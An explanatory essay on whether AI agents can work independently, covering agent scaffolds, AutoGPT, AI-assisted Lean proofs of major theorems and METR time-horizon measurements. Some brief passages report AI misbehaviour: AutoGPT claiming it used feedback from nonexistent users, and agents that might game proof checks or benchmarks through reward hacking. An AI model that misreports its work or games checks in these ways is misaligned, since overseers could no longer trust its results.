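# Whether language models can work independently on open-ended tasks without human prompting, goals or context

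## What it means to work without prompting, goals or context

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Since 2023, developers have been wrapping these models in software that lets them run commands, search the web, edit files and respond to what comes back. People call such a system an agent. Agents can now work for more than a day on a task someone has given them. The dispute is over whether an agent could decide what is worth doing, break it into parts, keep going and judge whether the result is good, without anyone telling it to.

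Whether a language model can work independently on open-ended tasks depends on whether people withhold prompts, goals, context or some combination of these, and on what the software supplies in their place.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Between requests, a language model does nothing at all. It computes when a program sends it text, and it stops when the reply is complete. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, give the standard description. Text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $z$, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$:

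$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z)$$

A language model computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the tokens so far, and software uses them to draw one token at a time. The model learns these probabilities first from a very large body of human writing and then, more briefly, from training that rewards outputs that are correct or that people prefer.

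A program turns a model into an agent by calling it repeatedly. Engineers call the software that does this a scaffold or harness. It includes the loop, the tools, any stored notes, the standing instructions and any automatic messages. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types a request, such as one for an architecture diagram in a project's documentation. The scaffold puts the request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model's output is either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool request, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. It ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, and control returns to the user.

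The loop of written reasoning, action and observation goes back to *ReAct* (2022). Only the actions, not the written "thoughts", affect the outside world or bring back information from it. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe both the reasoning and the actions as predictions of what text is likely to come next. That is accurate, but it doesn't settle how much such a loop can get done.

Not every program that calls a model repeatedly is an agent in this sense. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the developer codes the steps in advance, while in an agent, the model directs the process. A workflow can run unattended all night and still be poor evidence of independence, because a programmer has already planned the steps.

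Much of what the model reads does not come from the user. Before the user's request, Codex inserts general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The standing instructions that a model reads first in a session are called the system prompt. All this text, together with the model's output, has to fit in the context window, the most text the model can take into account at one time. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

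Work that outlasts one context window needs persistent memory, meaning files that the agent writes and can read again after the window is cleared. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, say that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Anthropic offers a tool to address this. According to the documentation for its *Memory tool*, turning the tool on automatically adds instructions to the system prompt for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else, record its progress, and assume that the context window might be lost at any moment. An agent that keeps notes may therefore be doing so because it was instructed to.

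How much of this support a model needs varies from one release to the next. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and these assumptions become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers built resets into the scaffold. A result from one pairing of model and scaffold is therefore weak evidence of how the next pairing will perform.

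### The four things people supply

A manager who tells a new programmer to fix a bug is supplying a goal. The manager supplies context by explaining which customers complained and where the code is, prompts the programmer to continue by asking every hour how the work is going, and checks the result by testing the fix before it ships.

Prompting, context, feedback and goals can each be removed while the others stay. A manager who tells a programmer to fix a bug, explains everything and leaves for a week has removed only the prompting. A manager who checks in all day but never says where the code is has removed context, which the programmer will have to find. Without tests or review, the programmer must judge alone whether the bug is actually fixed. A manager could also hand over the code, the complaints and the sales figures, ask every morning what comes next, and review all the work without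 ever setting a goal.

The instruction "improve the product" gives a programmer a direction but leaves them to decide whether customers need speed, a lower price or fewer crashes. A programmer given no instructions has to find the direction too, but still knows that the employer sells software and presumably wants them to write some.

The same inputs reach an agent through different channels:

| Human input | How it usually reaches an agent | What the agent must do without it |
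|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user's request, or a line in the system prompt | Choose something to work on |
| Context | Background in the prompt, files in the workspace | Go looking, or ask |
| Prompting to continue | A person's next message | Keep going until the work is finished |
| Check on the result | Tests, a reviewer, a paying customer | Judge its own work |

Software can also supply an input that a person would otherwise provide. If the scaffold sends "continue" whenever the agent stops, no person is prompting the agent, but it still isn't continuing on its own. Similarly, a game that announces when a player has won checks the agent's success without a person watching.

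Whether an agent works alone also depends partly on its settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from capability. An agent that stops to ask permission may only be doing what its developer configured, so its pauses are weak evidence that it could not have continued. The framework has five levels, which differ in the user's role. It illustrates all of them with the same user request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT. The example therefore shows the user stepping back after the goal is set, but not what happens when nobody sets one.

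### Why the strict reading fails

In the strict sense, a language model can't do anything with no prompt, no goal and no context. Someone could leave $z$ empty in the formula above, but a program would still have to request the first token, and a person would have had to start that program.

Experiments designed to remove the task have still prompted the agent in some way. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, used a system prompt telling agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted, which is itself an instruction. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, assigned no objective, but their software opened each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) write in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* that "there is no absolute open-endedness." They say an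 agent's implementation and system prompt always constrain it, even when the prompt is as vague as an order to maximise its long-term creative impact.

No system could work without any prompting, goals or context at all, so this standard can't distinguish one system from another. A new programmer would also fail it, because they start the job with an education, a contract and some understanding of what office work involves.

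A practical way to assess independence is to ask how little people need to supply for an agent to do substantive work. The answer is a matter of degree, so it can distinguish an agent that needs a page of instructions and a test suite from one that needs a sentence. When people stop supplying an input, it is also necessary to check whether the agent now supplies it or whether it comes from the scaffold or the environment.

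### Bounded tasks, open-ended tasks and useful work

A bounded task has a stated question and a known way to tell whether it is done. Proving a given theorem is a bounded task, even if the theorem is hard. An open-ended task has no fixed end state, so the agent must decide both what to do and what would count as success.

The literature uses "open-ended" loosely. Schluntz and Zhang call a problem open-ended when nobody can predict how many steps it will take, which would include a difficult bug. Nachkov and colleagues reserve the word for environments with no final objective. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) similarly describes open-ended tasks as ones where the agent has to work out how success is defined. These last two usages are narrower and better for judging independence, because a task with unpredictable steps can still have a known goal.

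In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), a group of agents had to coordinate, recover from failures and pursue a goal for more than a day. Nobody could have listed the steps in advance, but the task was bounded because anyone can recognise when the game has been beaten. Along the way, such agents adopt subgoals, intermediate aims that matter because they help to reach a larger one. Picking good subgoals takes skill, but the agent can judge them by how well they serve the larger aim. It has no such standard for a self-chosen goal, which is one it states for itself when no person has assigned any. Researchers call agents built to set their own goals autotelic.

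Substantive work is work that is useful to someone. It can be modest, like a small repair to a program people rely on, and nobody need have asked for it. A long transcript full of plans doesn't count, because an agent running in a loop will keep producing text and files for as long as somebody pays for the computing. When Nachkov and colleagues left their agent without user prompts, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter. It solved the tasks it set itself very well, but the programs were probably of little use to anyone, since similar ones already existed.

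### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The first popular attempts to have language models work without a person directing each step came in spring 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on March 30, and Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI followed on April 2. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* explained at the time that both projects applied existing models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, in a new way rather than training new ones.

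IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* explains that a user starts the program by entering an objective and one initial task. The program then repeatedly carries out a task, creates new ones and prioritizes the list. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) gives the example of a seven-day meal plan. The model would first write a to-do list (research healthy meal plans, plan the week, write out the recipes), and the software would then have it tackle one item at a time. Fortune (2023) claimed that BabyAGI could also handle larger projects, such as planning and executing a campaign to grow a Twitter following, or creating and running a content marketing business.

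Avram Piltch tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI for Tom's Hardware that April and found no practical use that either did well. In the best session, AutoGPT built a three-page website for an invented company in about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. Piltch had specified a privacy policy saying that the company collects no user data, but the finished policy included a statement that it might collect several types of personal information. While writing a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT output a plan to test the draft on a sample of users and, about ten seconds later, a claim that it had refined the text using their feedback, though there were no users. BabyAGI's default objective was "Solve World Hunger". When Piltch instead asked for five tutorials, it wrote the first, then replaced the whole list and began again at number one, continuing until he stopped it.

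In these failures, people supplied the goal and the software did most of the prompting, but there was little context and no independent check. Piltch had said almost nothing about the imaginary company, and AutoGPT couldn't ask follow-up questions, so it made up the details. The model approved its own work, and without a person typing each prompt, nobody was there to notice that the privacy policy was wrong.

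Most users had given up on both programs by the end of 2023. Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, attributes their failures to compounding errors, an idea from earlier research on imitation. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to copy Ross's own driving in a kart-racing game. Ross drove well, so the recordings contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. Once the network drifted a little off course, it faced situations it hadn't seen in training, made more mistakes, and ended up off the track. GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitating text, and Lee suspects that it failed in much the same way. Lee inferred this from how the failures looked, but it fits what Piltch saw.

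In 2024, AI companies began to devote a growing share of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. For example, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on math and programming problems whose answers software could check. Lee reports that by the second half of that year, some systems could consistently complete complex assignments with many steps. The 2026 Minecraft run was roughly what AutoGPT's users had hoped for. The agents were still given their goal, but the researchers, who could pause or stop them at any time, had no cause to intervene. This time a separate agent watched for cheating and people reviewed a sample of the logs, so the check did not rely on the players' assessments of themselves.

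### The main positions

Few people now doubt that agents can pursue goals they are given, and the disagreement is now about where the goals come from. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that current agents explore "stochastically", or by random variation, and that the field should reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that to some degree meet stricter conditions, including coming up with what to investigate themselves. Franceschelli and Musolesi grant that agents already produce novel and valuable results, but argue that the most creative of these owe a great deal to careful prompting. They cite Einstein and Infeld's remark that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". Nachkov and colleagues attribute the weakness to training, which has taught models to solve tasks but probably not to choose them. They see no reason why models could not learn that from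 experience too. Cloos and colleagues believe that agents already generate activities of their own and become more capable by pursuing them.

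## Solving stated mathematical problems, from olympiads to the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematics olympiad is a good model of a bounded task because the organizers supply almost everything except the solution. The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for secondary-school students, gives contestants three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. Graders follow a marking scheme that gives up to seven points per problem, or 42 in total. Anyone who proposes a problem must submit a solution with it, so contestants, unlike mathematicians working on an open problem, know that an answer exists and that a very good student could find it in the time allowed.

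In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think both read the problems and wrote proofs in English within the contest's time limit. Each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's.

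By 2025, people no longer supplied the translation or the extra days, but they still supplied the goal, the stopping time and the check on the result. Google also supplied some context: good solutions to other problems and general hints about olympiad questions. Nobody supplied the approach, which a solver finds by guessing at an intermediate claim that might help, trying to prove it, and dropping it if the attempt leads nowhere. Choosing those claims means choosing subgoals, and models could do it well enough for arguments a few pages long.

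Developers then moved on to open problems. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning to use proof-checking software. Three former medalists could not mark hundreds of research papers, or a single proof of 17 million lines, the way they can mark six olympiad answers.

### Checking a proof by computer

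Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which an author writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. Mathlib, a shared library, holds definitions of standard objects and proofs of standard results that authors can build on. Mathematicians call converting an ordinary proof into such code "formalization". The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that checking a proof in Lean is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

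Writing Lean by hand is slow, which limited its use for years. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that by September 2026 people no longer needed to, because AI could generate Lean code just as it generates Python. This lets the agent loop run on mathematics unsupervised. The agent writes a proof and runs Lean, which either accepts the proof or returns an error message showing where it failed. The agent then uses the message to try again. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so a haphazard search doesn't make the result less reliable.

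The effect on long projects is large. Compounding errors probably explain why AutoGPT went off course in 2023, and a long proof is even less forgiving, since one false lemma can ruin everything that depends on it. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems. Suppose agents got each one right 99.99% of the time, independently, and nobody could spot the mistakes. The chance that all of them were right would be

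$$0.9999^{29511} \approx 0.05.$$

Now suppose that a checker rejects every faulty attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the agent needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so an agent that succeeds only one time in ten needs about ten. Its failed attempts waste computing time but introduce no errors into the proof or the theorems that build on it. Most other work, including most scientific research, has no such checker.

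A person still has to check that a Lean proof establishes the intended theorem. An agent could prove a weaker statement that resembles the theorem, or slip in an unproved assumption. It could also exploit a bug in Lean itself, which had one in 2026 that affected its soundness (its guarantee never to accept a false proof). Xena therefore recommends tests for AI-written Lean code before anyone relies on it, and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's October papers. About 45% of those papers came with Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

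### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, but they do so irregularly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked their distribution to a function that mathematicians now call the zeta function. For complex numbers $s$ with real part greater than 1, it is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s},$$

and there is exactly one natural way to extend it to all other complex numbers except $s = 1$. The function is zero at the negative even integers. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

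An equivalent version is directly about primes. Let $\Lambda(n)$ equal $\log p$ when $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and zero otherwise. The hypothesis is true exactly when there is a constant $C$ such that, for every $X \geq 2$,

$$\left| \sum_{n \leq X} \Lambda(n) - X \right| \leq C \sqrt{X} \, (\log X)^2 .$$

Proving the Riemann hypothesis was a precise goal, set more than 160 years earlier, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had wanted to work on the problem since student days. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's model.

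Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the approach. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had noticed two quite different ideas at work in a simplified setting, wanted to combine them, and steered the search toward a similar situation in the real problem. After that, by Alpöge's account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

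Alpöge gives one example in detail. The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which established an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. There the task is to bound the number of points on a curve, $N$. Stepanov constructed a function that is not identically zero but vanishes at every one of those points, with multiplicity at least $m$. (The polynomial $(x-2)^3$, for example, vanishes at 2 with multiplicity 3.) If such a function can have at most $D$ zeros, counted with multiplicity, then

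$$mN \leq D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \leq \frac{D}{m}.$$

A higher multiplicity gives a tighter bound, provided $D$ does not grow as fast. Mathematicians normally detect multiplicity by taking derivatives, and Alpöge compares looking for it among the integers to trying to differentiate a whole number.

The substitute was a chain of theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift would imitate some of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested using $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, so the chain grows without limit as $X$ does. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish mathematicians, and mentions tens of comparable moments.

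This is good evidence that a model can contribute a central idea to a very hard problem, but weaker evidence that it can work alone, because Alpöge picked the problem, chose the region to search and stayed involved throughout. The announcement's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI released a result involving a "Stepanov determinant", to November 16. Still, Claude did more than carry out Alpöge's plan. The finished argument relies on automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a subject in which Alpöge had little expertise, and he released the proof before mastering all the mathematics in it.

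A few months earlier, someone had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis, and Anthropic reported in August that Claude had not found a proof. The different outcome in November doesn't show how much Alpöge's guidance helped, because OpenAI's October result came out between the two attempts and Anthropic's models may also have improved.

Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds, which correspond to the tests that Xena had set out the week before:

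1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Volunteers isolated Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, some of them by outside programmers in other languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

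The checks ran on an inert export, which malicious code in the original files could not have affected. Michael Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files on servers at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend.

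Nobody had to follow the argument to do any of this. The verification needed a mathematician's judgment only for the statement being proved, which is a few lines long and predates the proof. Understanding came more slowly. By November 22, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still reduced the key inequality to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them.

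### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a telephone company wants to connect a set of towns and knows what each possible cable would cost. The cheapest network that links every town is a minimum spanning tree. The company can easily find one by sorting the cables by price and going down the list, laying each cable unless its two towns are already connected. It is harder to determine how fast an algorithm can be when there are very many possible cables.

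Any algorithm has to read every price, so none can beat linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the input. Researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that makes random choices. The best guarantee for a deterministic one was slower by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which grows without limit but stays below 5 for any input that could physically exist. The gap had no practical importance, but experts had been unable to close it for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

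Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap on November 23 with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). In a passage Aaronson quotes, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra at high effort settings, "with minimal human intellectual intervention." Their own work was to verify the result carefully, then simplify and clarify it. The statement is credible because researchers seldom gain by giving away credit for the main idea of a major paper.

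In this case the model came up with the approach, whereas Alpöge had partly supplied it for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had set the goal long before and defined exactly what would count as success. The quoted passage is less clear about who kept the work going, because "minimal human intellectual intervention" would be accurate whether the authors typed one request and left or typed "keep going" every hour for a week.

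The check was also more traditional. According to the paper, its authors verified the ideas themselves, rather than relying on Lean for the final check as with Alpöge's proof. This is practical for a paper that three specialists can read.

### Splitting up Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to formalize the theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, tested whether Claude could make progress on the same task. A team of dozens of agents finished the formalization in 11 days in August, and Anthropic published the result in September.

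The agents already had a theorem known to be true and a large literature explaining why. The task was difficult because of its size. A formal proof has to include the steps that a published proof skips because experts consider them obvious, and the whole theories that the published proof cites from other papers.

The standard proof shows how such a problem comes apart. If the theorem holds for some exponent, it also holds for every multiple of that exponent, so it is enough to prove it for 4 and for the odd primes. Fermat dealt with 4 and Euler with 3. For a prime $p \geq 5$, suppose that a solution did exist, so that $a^p + b^p = c^p$. After suitable adjustments, one can use it to define the curve

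$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p).$$

Ken Ribet proved that this curve could not have a technical property called modularity, which connects a curve to a certain kind of symmetric function. Wiles proved that every curve of this type must be modular, with a crucial part done jointly with Richard Taylor. Together the two results rule out the curve, so no solution exists. This reduces the problem to a handful of smaller theorems, each of which splits into many more.

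Lean lets different agents work on parts of a proof separately. An agent can prove that a theorem $T$ follows from two lemmas, $A$ and $B$, before anyone has proved either lemma. One agent can then take $A$ while another takes $B$ or splits it further. The proof of $T$ depends only on what the lemmas state, so $A$ can be proved by any method, and the agent working on $T$ never needs to read that proof. Once every lemma is proved, the parts fit together without changes, and Lean checks the whole proof.

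#### How the agents shared the work

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Peng and Chen's lab at Columbia University, DAPLab (2026), describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. According to Lance Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and an agent looking for work could search the platform for unproved pieces that were ready. Each statement sat in its own file with its proof and compiled independently, which kept agents from overwriting one another's work.

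The run began in the early hours of August 7. The theorem's statement was added to the platform as a card later that day, and the theorem was proved on August 17. According to Anthropic's technical report, the result includes the 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. At 13 million lines, it is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

Anthropic describes Claude as having worked "largely autonomously", while Martin mentions "direction from a researcher". Both can be true. No one person could have supervised half a million lemmas in 11 days, so the agents must have done nearly all of the splitting and proving themselves. But earlier attempts without Prove2Me had failed. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. People worked out why the project was stalling and built Prove2Me to give the agents a reliable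 shared record of what remained to be done. A long project needs such a record even when every participant is good at proving lemmas.

#### The second run

Anthropic then repeated the project without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the agents. This time 1,000 agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than the August run used. Each had its own isolated computer with no internet access. They shared files through Git, the standard tool for merging programmers' changes, and used an ordinary database to claim tasks and leave notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the August run, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

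The agents had substantial help at the start. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. People had therefore done much of the planning by breaking the proof into its main steps. The agents still had to work out how to get from each milestone to the next, which was most of the work by volume. Measuring how much the list mattered would require a controlled test with and without it.

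The developers also organized the team. They made one agent the lead, told it to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the other 999 to expect work from it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had described that August how agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with defined requests and results, but struggle as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Having a lead avoids that weakness. On Prove2Me, the graph of statements had kept the agents coordinated without a lead. The agents didn't have to invent the arrangement from nothing in either case.

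Nobody directed the mathematics during those 28.7 hours, but the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders, about one every hour and a half, that said how much time remained and encouraged it to continue. We can't tell from the experiment whether the lead would have carried on without them. The experiment does show that one person's attention was not essential, since general-purpose tools, a list of milestones and a timer were enough for a newer model.

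### Directing agents through the classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, because doing two of them in a row gives another of the 24 and each can be reversed. Every finite group breaks down into "simple" groups, much as molecules break down into atoms. The classification is the complete list of these simple groups, which consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups.

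On October 26, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom, an AI company, used about as many agents as Anthropic had in August, but with a much larger staff supporting them.

| Project | Human direction during the run | Agents | Time | Lean code |
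|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | One researcher | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million lines |
| Fermat, second run | None; 19 automatic reminders | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | One-seventh as long |
| Finite simple groups | A team of engineers and mathematicians | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million lines |

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people and displays the initial blueprint they gave the agents, a map of the statements to prove and the publications that contain them. Axiom thus chose to supply a plan and a team of specialists to direct the work on an assigned theorem of this size. That doesn't show the agents needed so much direction. The classification is far longer than Wiles's proof, and Axiom was trying to finish it rather than find out how few people it needed.

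The published literature contained errors. The published proof of one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, was faulty, although the theorem is true (John D. Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Specialists had relied on it for decades. Axiom's project found the problem and proved the theorem another way. A checker is valuable here because it applies the same standard to every line, including lines that everyone has stopped reading. It also helps agents working from a human plan, because a mistake in the plan eventually produces a proof that won't compile instead of a false conclusion several weeks later.

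### Deciding which theorems are worth proving

The proof checker Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. An agent could prove that $1 + 1 = 2$, then that $2 + 1 = 3$, and so on forever, and Lean would accept every proof even though the theorems would interest no one.

Mathematicians had answered that question years or decades in advance for the famous results of 2026. On November 23, the same day as the spanning tree paper, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in the 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is defined by the formula for the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus. There are efficient ways to calculate the determinant using additions and multiplications, and Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent.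 On a first look, Aaronson found the two proofs similar in technique. Two companies released proofs on the same day because the conjecture was already a well-known target, as a warm-up to the most famous open problem in computer science, whether P equals NP, and not because their models had each come to it out of interest.

A valid proof of an important theorem can still be poor mathematics by other standards. OpenAI's October results included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages about the paper from Moshkovitz, who had worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as Aaronson had known her. She found it so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help, with citations that were often irrelevant. Anthropic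 also acknowledges that its Fermat code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Lean's kernel gave the agents no feedback on whether a person could learn from the proof or reuse it.

Moshkovitz also imagined a future in which mathematics would be "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" for AI to check and implement. People would still choose the goals. The unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis reported in August is a small sign that models might come to choose some of them. During that attempt, Claude reached a different result that nobody had requested. According to Anthropic, it offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out what was new in the result and how it related to earlier work, while another staff member, Eric Easley, worked with Claude to formalize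 it in Lean. Claude had picked out the result as worth reporting, but it was working in that part of mathematics only because a person had sent it there.

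## Assigned software and research tasks, measured by how long people take

Most software and research work has nothing like Lean to certify it. An engineer can run tests, but they catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. The tasks also vary so much that they are hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts them on one scale by measuring how long they take skilled people. If professionals need two hours to find a bug, finding it is a two-hour task, even if an agent does it in ten minutes.

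METR uses how long people take to complete tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which has since become the most widely cited evidence that agents can handle longer and longer assignments.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

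For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. With two people, that means multiplying their times and taking the square root, so one hour and four hours give two hours. An ordinary average would give two and a half, because slow attempts pull it up more. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who tested the task for quality.

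METR then runs the model in a scaffold six times on each task, with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look at any run that might involve reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without really doing the task.

The last step, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also sets out, is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time. If $t$ is the time people take, the curve has the form

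$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For the 80% horizon, set the probability to 0.8, which gives $(t/h)^b = \tfrac{1}{4}$ and therefore

$$t = \frac{h}{4^{1/b}}.$$

A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and $b = 1$ would have an 80% horizon of two hours. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase as going from four to eight.

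### Estimates from a few minutes to a working week

METR's estimates grew from minutes to most of a day in under three years:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
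| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | |

The first four rows come from January 2026. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March considered that much too conservative. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, however, because the set has few very long tasks and the model could do nearly all of them.

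METR tested the early version of Mythos Preview in March and published the result in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model passes almost every task, the results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. The fitted curve still crosses 50% at some length, but that length depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

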